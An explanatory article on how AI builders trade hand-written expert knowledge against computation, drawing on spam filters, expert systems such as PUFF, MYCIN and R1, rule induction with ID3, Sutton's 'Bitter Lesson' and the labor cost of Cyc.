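# Trading computation for hand-built knowledge in artificial intelligence

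## The two costs of building an AI system: expert labor and computation

People who understand a task can build an artificial intelligence (AI) system by writing down how to do the task in a form a computer can follow, which takes the time of specialists and programmers. Programmers can also set up a procedure that works out the behavior from examples, which takes computation. Builders can often trade some labor for computation, or the reverse, and replacing labor with computation has become far less expensive as computers have become cheaper.

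Symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI", covers programs that work by explicit rules, logic or search over structures that people wrote. One kind is the expert system, which *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defined as a program that applies substantial knowledge of a specific area of expertise to solving problems. That knowledge usually consisted of rules elicited from specialists. The work of eliciting it, writing it in a usable form and keeping it correct is called knowledge engineering. A learning method avoids most of this work by setting a program's behavior from examples or from trial and error.

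The claim to examine is that symbolic systems are cheap in computation and dear in expert labor, and that learning methods are the reverse.

### One spam filter built twice

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described building a junk email filter both ways. He spent about six months on the hand-written version, which looked for signs of spam such as a "Dear Friend" opening or a subject line in capitals ending in a row of exclamation marks. It was easy to start, since a test for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his good mail. The last few percent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages.

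Then he tried counting. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones, had a program split them into words, and counted how often each word occurred in each pile. From the counts the program gave every word a probability that a message containing it is spam. (Graham doubled the counts from the good pile, to make wrongful blocking less likely.) When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them. With probabilities p₁ to p₁₅, the message is spam with probability

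P = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

and the filter blocks anything above 0.9. By Graham's account it missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. The counts also turned up signs that he had not thought of. The string "ff0000", which is the web code for bright red, indicated spam as well as any pornographic term did.

These figures come from one man's mailbox, and Graham gives no overall score for the finished hand-written filter. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) had already reported a more careful test in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*. They ran the 58 keyword patterns that shipped with Microsoft Outlook 2000 on 1,099 real messages, 481 of them spam. The patterns caught 53% of the spam, and 95% of the messages they blocked were spam, so they caught 255 spam messages and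 blocked 13 good ones. The researchers judged their own trained filter, which was of the same general type as Graham's, "by far superior". The comparison slightly favored the trained filter, because it learned from one user's mail and nobody had tuned the patterns to that user. But tuning takes time and expertise, as Androutsopoulos and colleagues point out, so it would have added to the expert labor the patterns required.

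Computation and expert labor each have a one-time part and a recurring part. Training compute is the computation used once to produce a learned system, which here was the pass over 8,000 messages. Running compute is the computation needed for each later use, which here means splitting one message into words and looking them up. Writing the rules by hand took six months of one-time labor, but somebody has to rewrite them when spammers change their wording. The learned filter needs upkeep too, though it takes less effort. Graham proposed a second delete button, "delete-as-spam", so that users would supply fresh examples while reading their mail. Those clicks are still human work, as was sorting the first 8,000 messages, but the labor was more spread out and took less skill than writing rules.

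### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

The larger cost of an expert system is labor. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) gives an unusually clear account of this cost for PUFF, an early expert system that Feigenbaum's Stanford group built with a San Francisco hospital to diagnose lung disease from breathing tests. All of PUFF's medical knowledge was written as 55 IF–THEN rules. One rule is roughly that if the patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways and at least a mild defect in gas diffusion, and two measures of lung volume exceed set limits, there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale to 1) that the obstruction is emphysema.

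The engineers got the rules from a lung specialist by working through 100 chosen cases with him. They wrote down what he said, ran the program on more cases, and went back to him when it misdiagnosed one. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with the expert between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly a match was defined. The work took under 50 hours of the expert's time and under 20 weeks of engineering, or roughly three rules a week.

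Feigenbaum presented that as surprisingly fast, and one reason for the speed is that his group did not have to build an inference engine, the general-purpose code that decides which rule to apply next. An expert system keeps this engine separate from its knowledge base, the store of facts and rules. Kamen (1987), in *Knowledge Acquisition*, explains that builders could therefore remove the rules from one system and reuse the rest as a "shell". PUFF ran on the engine of MYCIN, an earlier program for diagnosing infections. Builders could reuse an engine in a new field, but they had to write new rules for every application.

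In the same paper, Feigenbaum argued more generally that a program's power came mainly from its specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its inference method. He therefore called acquiring that knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building useful systems. He used the phrase while explaining why the group built META-DENDRAL, a program meant to reduce expert labor by inferring rules of chemical analysis from measurements on known molecules.

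Vlaanderen (1990), in *Automated Knowledge Acquisition for Expert Systems*, found that most writers on the subject repeated this complaint, citing either Feigenbaum or a 1983 textbook. Kamen, writing for a US Navy laboratory, called knowledge acquisition the largest single problem in the field and said it could take engineers and experts months or years. As Feigenbaum put it, a skilled person "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Vlaanderen adds that experts seldom have to explain themselves to a listener with no background knowledge, such as a computer, and that much of what they know comes to mind only while they are handling a case. In companies, an expert whom the program might replace also had little reason to help.

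Nobody directly measured how much computation could have replaced an hour of an expert's time, but Gaines (1989), in *An Ounce of Knowledge Is Worth a Ton of Data*, measured something close to it, the number of examples a learning program needs to make up for what the expert leaves out. He took a small textbook problem about contact lenses, with 24 possible cases and a known solution of six rules, and corrupted it by giving some cases the wrong answer or adding irrelevant attributes. He then fed the cases bit by bit to a rule-inducing program until it recovered the correct rules, and repeated each condition on ten random data sets.

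| What the expert supplies | Average number of data items needed |
|---|---|
| The exact rules | 6 |
| A hand-picked set of critical cases | 18 |
| A source of correct cases | 90 |
| Cases with 10% wrong answers | 123 |
| Cases with one irrelevant attribute | 160 |
| Cases with 25% wrong answers | 326 |
| Cases with five irrelevant attributes | 641 |
| Cases with 10% wrong answers and one irrelevant attribute | 1,970 |

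In this problem, one correct rule was equivalent to 15 clean examples, or about 330 bad ones. Wrong answers alone added 33 examples to the 90 needed, and an irrelevant attribute alone added 70, but the two together added nearly 1,900 (last row). An expert who can identify which attributes matter but can't state a single rule therefore still saves a great deal of data.

Gaines acknowledged that this was one toy problem and that he could not yet tell how the ratios would generalize. The last average is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 1,046 across the ten data sets. His exchange rate is between knowledge and data, so converting it to money would also require knowing how many hours each rule took to produce and how much computation each example required.

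### Pricing the trade

Economists usually draw such a trade as a curve on a graph with one input on each axis. Here the inputs are labor, in person-years (one person's full-time work for a year), and computation, in FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual unit). The curve joins all the combinations that yield a system of the same fixed quality. It slopes downward because a builder who uses more of one input needs less of the other. A hand-built system sits at the end with much labor and little computation, a learned system sits at the opposite end, and hybrids lie between. A method's compute requirement, meaning the computation it needs to reach a stated performance, is therefore a single number only when the amount of labor is specified.

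The curve shows what is possible, and prices decide which point on it is cheapest. An invented example makes this concrete; none of its numbers describes a real system. Suppose that two routes lead to equally good programs:

- The hand-built route takes 10 person-years and 10¹⁵ FLOP.
- The learned route takes 1 person-year and 10²⁰ FLOP.

A person-year costs $200,000, and one FLOP costs p dollars. The hand-built program then costs $2,000,000 + 10¹⁵p and the learned one $200,000 + 10²⁰p. Setting the two equal gives

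p = $1,800,000 / (10²⁰ − 10¹⁵) ≈ $1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per FLOP.

The 10¹⁵ hardly matters, being a hundred-thousandth of the other figure. Below that price the learned route wins.

| Price per FLOP | Hand-built route | Learned route |
|---|---|---|
| $10⁻¹² | $2,001,000 | $100,200,000 |
| $10⁻¹³ | $2,000,100 | $10,200,000 |
| $1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | $2,000,018 | $2,000,000 |
| $10⁻¹⁵ | $2,000,001 | $300,000 |
| $10⁻¹⁶ | $2,000,000 | $210,000 |

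The two methods stay the same from row to row, and only the price of computation falls. Building the program by hand requires almost no computation, so the cost of that approach stays at $2 million, while the cost of the learning method drops by a factor of nearly 500.

The example so far leaves out the recurring costs. With those included, the cost of a system over its lifetime is

w(L + mT) + p(F + fN)

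where w is the yearly wage, L the person-years to build the system, m the person-years of upkeep in each of T years, F the training compute and f the running compute for each of N uses. These terms can move the break-even price a long way in either direction. If the hand-built program needs one extra person-year of upkeep annually for five years, the threshold rises to $2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the learned route wins sooner. If instead the learned program needs an extra 10¹² FLOP per use and people use it a billion times, its running compute comes to ten times its training compute. The threshold then drops to about $1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. A comparison that counts training alone can pick the wrong winner.

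If only two mixtures of labor and computation are available, the builder switches all at once when the price crosses the threshold. If many are available, the shift is gradual, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures its strength. σ is the percentage change in the ratio of computation to labor divided by the percentage change in the price of labor relative to computation. The inputs replace each other easily when σ is above 1, but a shortage of either limits the usefulness of the other when σ is below 1. Suppose computation becomes 100 times cheaper while wages stay the same. If σ is 2, builders use 10,000 times as much computation per person-year as before, and computation takes a larger share of the budget. If σ is 0.5, they use only 10 times as much, and computation's share shrinks.

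The value of σ for AI is not settled. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it for research at leading AI laboratories and gets opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, labor and computation are strong substitutes. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and puts σ near zero, which would mean that adding more of only one input helps very little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck, in which each extra unit of computation is worth less if the computation available to AI research agents grows much faster than the human labor alongside them. Both works concern the production of new methods, however, and σ may differ for the choice between rules and examples in a single program.

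### Two readings of "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known statement about this trade, Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), gives no figures. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation win in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers plan as if the computation available to them will never grow, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a research project, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the programs built on human knowledge.

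His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, a US defense agency sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and lost to entrants using statistical methods that did much more computation. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied instead on massive search, which used computation while the program ran, and learning played little part. Searching positions by rules that people wrote is symbolic AI by the usual definition, so the claim that symbolic systems need little computation must be qualified. They need none for training, but a program that searches can use as much computation while running as its owner will pay for.

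One can read Sutton's essay as arguing that hand-built knowledge lost because a person-year stayed expensive while a FLOP became much cheaper (see the table above). Sutton has roughly accepted this reading. He answered "Yep" in September 2025 when the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation, which grows exponentially.

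Sutton goes further in parts of the essay, writing that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". On this view, the curve has no labor-heavy end at higher levels of quality, and no number of person-years will get a builder there. Built-in knowledge also inhibits progress because hand-built parts complicate a method, so that it makes worse use of extra computation when that becomes available, and because researchers become attached to the approach in which they have invested.

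The difference matters because the two readings come apart if expert labor ever gets cheap. On the price reading hand-built systems would then become competitive again. If hand-built knowledge also hits a ceiling or gets in the way, cheap labor would only produce more of something that does not work well enough. Sutton's four cases cannot settle this, since in all of them computation was becoming cheaper and human labor was not. He also counts neither the hours nor the FLOP on either side. (The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the human ingenuity behind the winning systems belongs in their total cost.)

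The spam filters are a much smaller case, and counting the words in 8,000 emails took little computation even in 2002. Graham's rules stalled anyway, which supports the idea of a plateau. So does his explanation for putting off the statistical approach. He thought he was hooked on looking for spam features himself, which is much the kind of attachment Sutton describes. But the evidence from spam also suggests that built-in knowledge doesn't have to spoil a learning method. Androutsopoulos and colleagues reprint results from an earlier trained filter that caught 94.3% of spam using single words only. After its builders added hand-picked phrases and other message properties, it caught 98.3% and blocked no legitimate mail. The test used only 251 messages, and Sutton would presumably consider the improvement short-term, but it shows hand-picked knowledge and learning working together.

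A proper test would need a period in which labor gets cheaper along with computation. Patel asked Sutton whether hand-built solutions might make sense again once automated researchers are as plentiful as the computers they run on. Sutton doubted the idea made sense, but he also declined to defend the lesson as a law, calling it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not apply to the next 70 years.

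## Expert systems of the 1980s: rules written by hand and rules induced from examples

In 1980 Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, began using an expert system called R1, which its staff called XCON, to check customers' orders and work out how to assemble them. R1 is a good case for estimating the cost of expert labor, because its main author recorded how he built it and Digital then had to maintain it for years as the company's products changed.

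### How R1 configured a computer

Customers ordering a VAX-11/780 computer could choose from about 420 parts, and a typical order contained about 90. Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others left out essential ones. Technical editors at Digital checked the orders by hand, which held up production, and many attempts to automate the job had failed, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at the company. R1 added any missing parts to an order and drew diagrams showing the technicians where each part went.

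Anyone doing this job needs to know about eight properties of each part, such as its voltage, which comes to more than 3,300 facts. McDermott, the Carnegie-Mellon University researcher who wrote the program, explains in *R1* (1980) that these facts were easy to count. He had more trouble with the constraints on how parts fit together, because few of them had been written down.

One constraint concerns the frames, called backplanes, that circuit boards plug into. A backplane has four or nine slots, and a box holds up to five four-slot backplanes. One power regulator feeds the first two positions in the box, and another feeds the rest. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two four-slot ones, but not the second and third, because all the boards in a backplane must draw on the same regulator.

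R1 kept its rules in one store and a description of the current order in another, called working memory. It repeatedly found every rule whose conditions matched the contents of working memory, picked one, and "fired" it, meaning that it carried out the rule's action. The action changed the description, for instance by recording that a drive now had a place, and this changed which rules would match next. If two rules matched and one had all of the other's conditions and more, R1 picked the more specific one, so McDermott could add an exception without rewriting the general rule.

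One of the rules assigns disk drives to massbuses, the channels that connect disk and tape drives to the computer. In plain words:

- If R1 is now distributing devices among massbuses,
- and a single-port disk drive still has no massbus,
- and no dual-port drives are waiting (they go first),
- and R1 has worked out how many devices each massbus should carry,
- and some massbus already has a disk drive and should take more,
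- and R1 has worked out which cable the drive needs,
- then assign the drive to that massbus.

These detailed conditions saved computation. McDermott's shorter conference paper, also titled *R1* (1980), reports that any of about three rules could follow a typical rule, and that a configuration took about 800 steps. Searching blindly through the possible sequences would have taken an enormous amount of computation. R1 hardly searched, because its conditions were strict enough that nearly every rule that matched led toward an acceptable layout. It sometimes had to try a few sequences only when ordering the boards on one type of channel. R1 therefore used expert labor to avoid the kind of search that Deep Blue used to beat Kasparov. In a test on 50 orders, R1 fired an average of 1,056 rules per order and took 2.5 minutes of processor time on a PDP-10, a mainframe made by Digital.

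### Building R1 and keeping it up to date

McDermott began work on R1 in December 1978. Over the first four months he had five or six days of tutoring, read and reread two manuals, and wrote a version with fewer than 200 configuration rules, which could handle only the simplest orders. He spent the next four months showing its output to experts, who pointed out mistakes and told him what knowledge was missing. For each mistake, he found the rule at fault, asked the expert what was wrong with its conditions, and corrected the rule or split it in two. The configuration knowledge almost tripled in this period. By June 1980 R1 had 772 rules, of which 480 were about configuring computers and the rest held the general knowledge needed to apply those rules.

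In the late 1979 test, a team of six experts spent one to two hours on each of the 50 orders and found 12 errors in R1's knowledge. McDermott fixed the rules responsible and reran the orders, and R1 configured all of them correctly. This confirmed the repairs but couldn't show how often R1 would fail on new orders.

Building a usable system took eight months, plus testing. Keeping it up to date took longer and involved more people. Polit says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, because experts keep learning and a system that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. When R1 arrived at Digital with about 750 rules, it could configure many orders but was not yet dependable. Digital set up a maintenance group, mostly engineers with no expertise in AI, none of whom knew the programming language McDermott had used for R1. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from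 Carnegie-Mellon to take over.

By then R1 had about 1,000 rules, and by around 1984 it had 2,500, a net gain of perhaps 500 to 750 a year. The number of rules changed each year must have been higher, since correcting a rule doesn't alter the total. The growth came from repairs, new products and a wider job, as the larger system configured every VAX-11 made in the United States and some other machines.

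Polit does not give the size of R1's maintenance group, but he does describe its training. Digital eventually gave maintainers about a year of training, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. When the company acquired a second expert system, XSEL, which helped sales staff put orders together, R1's maintainers had no time for it, so Digital had to train others. In the formula for lifetime cost, the labor to build R1, L, was modest, and the labor to maintain it, mT, was much larger.

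The benefit is harder to establish. *A brief history of AI* (2021) credits R1 with adding $40 million to Digital's revenue in nearly four years. That figure comes from a later historical review and measures added revenue, not savings, so subtracting the cost of upkeep from it would not give a reliable profit.

### Counting rules per person-year

People often compare expert systems by how many rules each person-year produced. MYCIN, the program for diagnosing infections, took about 20 person-years and had about 500 rules, according to *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026), which relies on a project history from Stanford. Setting that beside PUFF and R1 gives very different rates:

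| System | Rules | Reported effort | Rules per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | about 500 | about 20 person-years | about 25 |
| PUFF | 55 | under 20 weeks of engineering | over 140 |
| R1, first version | 480 | eight months | up to 720 |

These figures do not show that R1's builders were nearly thirty times as productive as MYCIN's. The R1 figure assumes that McDermott worked alone, but Polit mentions several associates. More importantly, the projects involved different work. MYCIN's team was inventing methods, including a way to attach degrees of certainty to medical conclusions, and many features of later expert systems come from that project. PUFF's builders already had MYCIN's engine, and McDermott had a ready-made language for writing rules.

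A rule is not a standard unit, because the same logic can take more rules in one program than in another. BRCommunity, a trade site on business rules, gives an example that business people often count as two rules. Some software needs four rules to express it because it does not allow "or" inside a rule, while other software allows "else" and needs only one. Rule counts are also hard to compare between medicine and computer assembly, since one rule about infections may take far longer to elicit and check than one about cables.

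MYCIN's 20 person-years was also more than companies typically spent later. *Expert systems in UK business* puts the usual effort at between three person-months and two person-years, excluding maintenance. According to Weitz's *Managing Expert Systems* (1990), large systems took person-years to get from prototype to regular use, and updating them was often a large, continuing job.

### Deriving rules from examples

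Donald Michie, who led a machine-intelligence laboratory in Edinburgh, thought builders were asking experts for the wrong thing. An expert who trains an apprentice mostly presents a graded series of examples and doesn't recite rules, as Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, points out. His laboratory had also found that the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could put into words. On that evidence, writing rules by hand would get harder just where it was most valuable. Michie proposed rule induction, in which experts supply cases with the right answers and a program derives the rules. (He was not a neutral party, since his laboratory had developed software that a company sold for this purpose as Expert-Ease.)

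Most of these products were based on ID3, a program by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan. It produces a decision tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a conclusion. Lavrač and Mozetič describe the procedure in *Second generation knowledge acquisition methods and their application to medicine*. If all the cases belong to the same class, ID3 stops and records that class. Otherwise it picks the most informative attribute, divides the cases by that attribute's values, and repeats the procedure on each group.

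Here is an invented example with eight diseased plants, in which the task is to separate mildew disease from everything else.

| Plant | Growth on leaves | Weather | Field | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | wet | hill | mildew |
| 2 | yes | wet | valley | mildew |
| 3 | yes | wet | hill | mildew |
| 4 | yes | dry | valley | other |
| 5 | no | wet | hill | other |
| 6 | no | dry | valley | other |
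| 7 | no | dry | hill | other |
| 8 | no | wet | valley | other |

ID3 measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. If a share p of the group has mildew, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0 when all the plants have the same diagnosis and 1 when they split evenly. Three of the eight plants have mildew, so H starts at 0.95. Dividing them by growth on the leaves gives one group of four with three mildew cases (H = 0.81) and another group of four with none (H = 0). The average is 0.41. Dividing by weather leaves an average of 0.61, weighted by the size of the groups, and dividing by field leaves 0.91. Growth on the leaves therefore removes the most uncertainty, and the program asks about it first.

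The four plants without growth are all "other", so that branch needs no further split. Among the four with growth, weather separates the classes perfectly. The result is a single rule that diagnoses mildew if there is growth on the leaves and the weather was wet. The program never uses the field. The calculation takes only counting and a few logarithms, which was quick even on computers of the time.

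### The soybean study

The best-known test of the two methods side by side dealt with diseases of soybeans. Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in *Knowledge acquisition by encoding expert rules versus computer induction from examples*, a paper first published in 1980, set out to compare them because eliciting rules directly from experts took so much time and effort. The group, at the University of Illinois, worked with Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialized in these diseases. It drew up rules with him in the usual way, by questioning him. It also gave an induction program 307 diseased plants, each with a confirmed diagnosis and described by 35 attributes. It then tried both sets of rules on 376 new plants. Michie reports these results:

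| Source of the rules | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Jacobsen's original rules | 83% |
| Jacobsen's rules after he worked to improve them | 93% |
| Rules induced from the 307 cases | over 99% |

The induced rules got one plant wrong, while Jacobsen's original ones got about 64 wrong. According to Michie, Jacobsen then adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material.

Some of the gap may come from how the engineers turned the pathologist's knowledge into numbers. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, describe a later version of the system, in which each expert rule adds up weighted evidence. The rule for downy mildew has seven important conditions, which make up 80% of the score, and two confirming ones, which make up 20%. A sample plant meets six of the seven and one of the two, so its score is

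0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.79

and the program offers a diagnosis only above 0.65. The engineers assumed the 80–20 split and found the threshold by experiment. A poor choice of either would make an expert's rules look worse than his knowledge. The induced rules had a scoring method and threshold of their own, which the group also chose by experiment.

Another researcher, Marion Edwards, later could not reproduce the study's results for the expert's rules, even simple ones. Bloedorn (1992) passed on her notes in *Soybean data explanation*. She had used the publicly available version of the data, which she concluded was not the original. It listed 144 plants with "normal" stems as having fallen over, probably because someone had swapped the codes for yes and no. Correcting this and other contradictions made little difference to her results. In her tests the expert's rules found the right disease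 83% of the time on average, which happens to match Michie's figure. But they produced 1,065 diagnoses for 340 plants, about three each, so the right one often appeared alongside wrong ones.

Induction's advantage was large enough that it is probably real despite these doubts, but the exact percentages are uncertain and come from one expert and one crop. The study measured accuracy but not the work each method required. Induction also needed expert labor, because pathologists had to diagnose the plants used as examples. The comparison suggests that pathologists conveyed more of what they knew by diagnosing plants than by stating rules.

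### What induction saved and what it still needed

Quinlan's work on chess endgames comes closer to comparing the human labor and computing time involved. He wanted a program to recognize whether the side with a king and knight, facing a king and rook, would lose the knight or be checkmated within three moves, counting both players' moves. Acting as both expert and engineer, he spent months writing the best program he could by hand. Michie reports that ID3 produced an equally accurate program from 715 example positions in 34 seconds on a Cyber 172 mainframe, and that this program ran five times faster than the handwritten one.

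Induction could therefore reduce the computation needed to run a program as well as the labor of building it. Michie (1982) reports that on another chess classification task, a search program took 7.67 milliseconds per position, while an induced decision tree took 0.96 milliseconds and needed only slightly more memory. A table storing every answer took 1.12 milliseconds but needed 27 times as much memory as the tree.

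The 34 seconds do not include the work of choosing what the program should look at, which in this case meant 49 attributes of a chess position. ID3 could not invent attributes, and a poor choice could keep it from finding a simple rule. In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each with coordinates X and Y and a label for whether it lay on the line Y = X. Expert-Ease divided the graph into rectangular areas of "yes" and "no" instead of finding the obvious rule, which is to check whether the two numbers are equal. It would have needed more and more examples to make those areas accurate. The problem would have been trivial if someone had supplied the difference X − Y as an attribute.

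In Michie's experience, experts who struggled to state whole rules could easily say which measurements, or attributes, mattered. He also thought the program would ignore any extra ones they listed, but in Gaines's contact-lens experiments, five irrelevant attributes made the program need about seven times as many cases. Bloomfield repeats an example that shows why. If every patient in a small set of records has a different age, then age separates the diagnoses perfectly, even if it has nothing to do with the disease. An expert would notice that age was irrelevant, but might miss a more plausible attribute that was equally useless.

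Someone or something must also label the cases, and the effort this takes depends on the field. In some chess endgames, a computer can work backward from finished games to find the correct result for every position, so computation replaces the expert entirely. In other fields, one can wait and record what happens. Lavrač and Mozetič describe records of 286 breast cancer patients that included whether the disease had returned within five years of an operation. Rules induced from part of these records predicted the outcome correctly for 72% of the remaining patients, against 64% for five specialists. This was only slightly better than predicting "no recurrence" every time, which would be right about 70% of the time because the disease returns in only about 30% of patients. The outcomes didn't depend on expert judgment, but the nine attributes in the records didn't contain enough information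 to predict them well.

Pathologists labeled the soybean cases. Bloomfield doubted that learning from labeled cases got around the bottleneck as neatly as Michie hoped, because someone has to choose the cases carefully rather than collect them at random. He asked why we should assume that experts who cannot explain what their skill rests on can pick a set of examples that covers it. The soybean result suggests that they sometimes can, at least when the diseases are common and the list of symptoms is settled.

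Induced rules could also be unreadable. When Quinlan showed his decision tree to a chess master, the master could not understand it. Michie thought this unacceptable for uses such as nuclear power stations, and his remedy was to break a large problem into smaller ones and induce a short rule for each. WILLARD, a system for forecasting severe thunderstorms, had thirty such modules arranged about four levels deep. It needed only about 140 examples, but the arrangement of the modules was additional knowledge that the examples did not provide.

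Induction also changes upkeep, because a maintainer can add the cases that went wrong and run the program again instead of hunting for the faulty rule. But Michie expected customers to report errors in any system, and the engineer would then have to consult a specialist again to fix them. Induction would also not have suited all of R1's work. ID3 assigns each case to one of a few classes, while R1 had to arrange about 90 parts in a long series of dependent decisions. New products would have been an even bigger problem, because an induction program would have had no examples to learn from until engineers made some up. When Digital introduced a disk drive, its engineers already knew the voltage, cables and space it needed, and could write a rule before anyone had ordered one.

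## Cyc: 2,000 person-years of hand-written common sense

Expert systems could fail absurdly outside their specialty. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, liked to describe a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because the car had reddish spots. In 1984 he left Stanford to start Cyc, a project to write down the everyday knowledge that such programs lacked. The project took about 2,000 person-years over four decades, a hundred times as many as MYCIN.

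Lenat's first backer was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium that American companies had set up to counter a Japanese AI program. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) wrote that large programs were limited by the labor of building them and by their brittleness on unforeseen problems. They argued that machine learning and language understanding, which looked like ways around both limits, would not scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge.

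That left a circular problem, since a program needed common sense to learn from text and had no other easy way to get it. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the police, and he claimed that a program could not tell which group was meant from word statistics. His solution was to "prime the pump" by having people write about a million assertions by hand, after which the program would know enough to collect the rest by reading. The plan therefore required a great deal of human labor at the start, but computation would later take over most of the work.

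### What people wrote into Cyc

An assertion in Cyc is a statement so obvious that hardly anyone would print it. Lenat's examples include "You have to be awake to eat" and the observation that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. The staff wrote these in CycL, a formal language based on logic. "People love their children" looks like this in standard notation:

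(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

It means that for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y.

To find what was missing, the staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know at once that the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff member would then look for the most general version of this knowledge that is still usually true, such as "animals have heads", and add related assertions, such as that two horses don't share a head.

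Generalizing saved Cyc's builders an enormous amount of work. Among 10,000 common kinds of living thing, there are about 100 million pairs for which a program might need to know that nothing can be both. The builders linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one lies inside the other.

Almost every assertion has exceptions. People can usually see each other's noses, but not in total darkness. Cyc's builders therefore placed each assertion in one or more contexts, which are sets of shared assumptions such as a time, a place or a work of fiction. Cyc can answer that Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one without contradicting itself. Contexts also save writing, because assertions about 2023 don't all have to begin with "In 2023". By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, and people had to decide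 where each new assertion belonged.

### A chain of reasoning

Lenat and Marcus work through a question about a person watching their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The program starts by assuming that the answer is no, and then combines assertions until something contradicts that assumption:

1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the parent loves the girl.
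2. Someone who sees an event knows what happened and who did it, so the parent knows she has taken her first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the parent is happy.
5. Happy people smile, so the parent is smiling.

Step 5 contradicts the starting assumption, so the answer is yes, and the chain also explains why. It is a strong argument but not a proof, because each assertion is true by default and can have exceptions. Errors can add up over longer chains. If each of 100 steps were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be right only about 37% of the time.

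Lenat at first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, much as MYCIN's builders had done. He gave this up because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead gathers arguments for and against an answer and usually prefers the more specific. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if Fred lives in Vitoria and most people there speak Basque, Cyc concludes that Fred probably does too. (The claim about Vitoria is part of the example.)

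Finding such chains among millions of assertions was slow. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat seemed at first to think the main problem was finding correct inferences. A general theorem prover can in principle handle anything written in CycL, but the number of combinations it may have to try grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If ten assertions could apply at every step, a ten-step search would have 10¹⁰ possible paths, and 100 times as much computation would extend the search by only two steps.

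Cyc's programmers worked around this by writing specialized reasoners, 20 of them by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. One stores the answers to questions about location in advance, so that Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of following dozens of links. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff showed its reasoning to experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often wrote a new reasoner based on the answer. The general prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and Lenat's team turned it off around 2013.

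As with R1, expert labor replaced search, and Cyc needed little computation. It had no training compute in the usual sense, and Lenat and Marcus say it could answer common-sense questions almost instantly on an ordinary laptop.

### The cost of an assertion

The most complete public accounts of what it took to build Cyc come from Lenat and from a critic. *Cyc* (Liu, 2025), a history by a doctoral student at Berkeley, collects the figures that Lenat and his company, Cycorp, released over the years.

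| Date | Labor to date | Assertions | Spending to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 100 person-years | about 1 million hand-written, plus millions inferred | not given |
| 2001–2002 | not given | about 1.5 million | about $60 million |
| 2015 | not given | about 15 million | not given |
| 2023–2025 | about 2,000 person-years | about 30 million | about $200 million |

At $200 million for 30 million assertions, Cyc cost about $6.70 per assertion. The same calculation for 2001–2002 gives $40. The final totals also work out to 15,000 assertions per person-year, or one every eight minutes in a 2,000-hour year.

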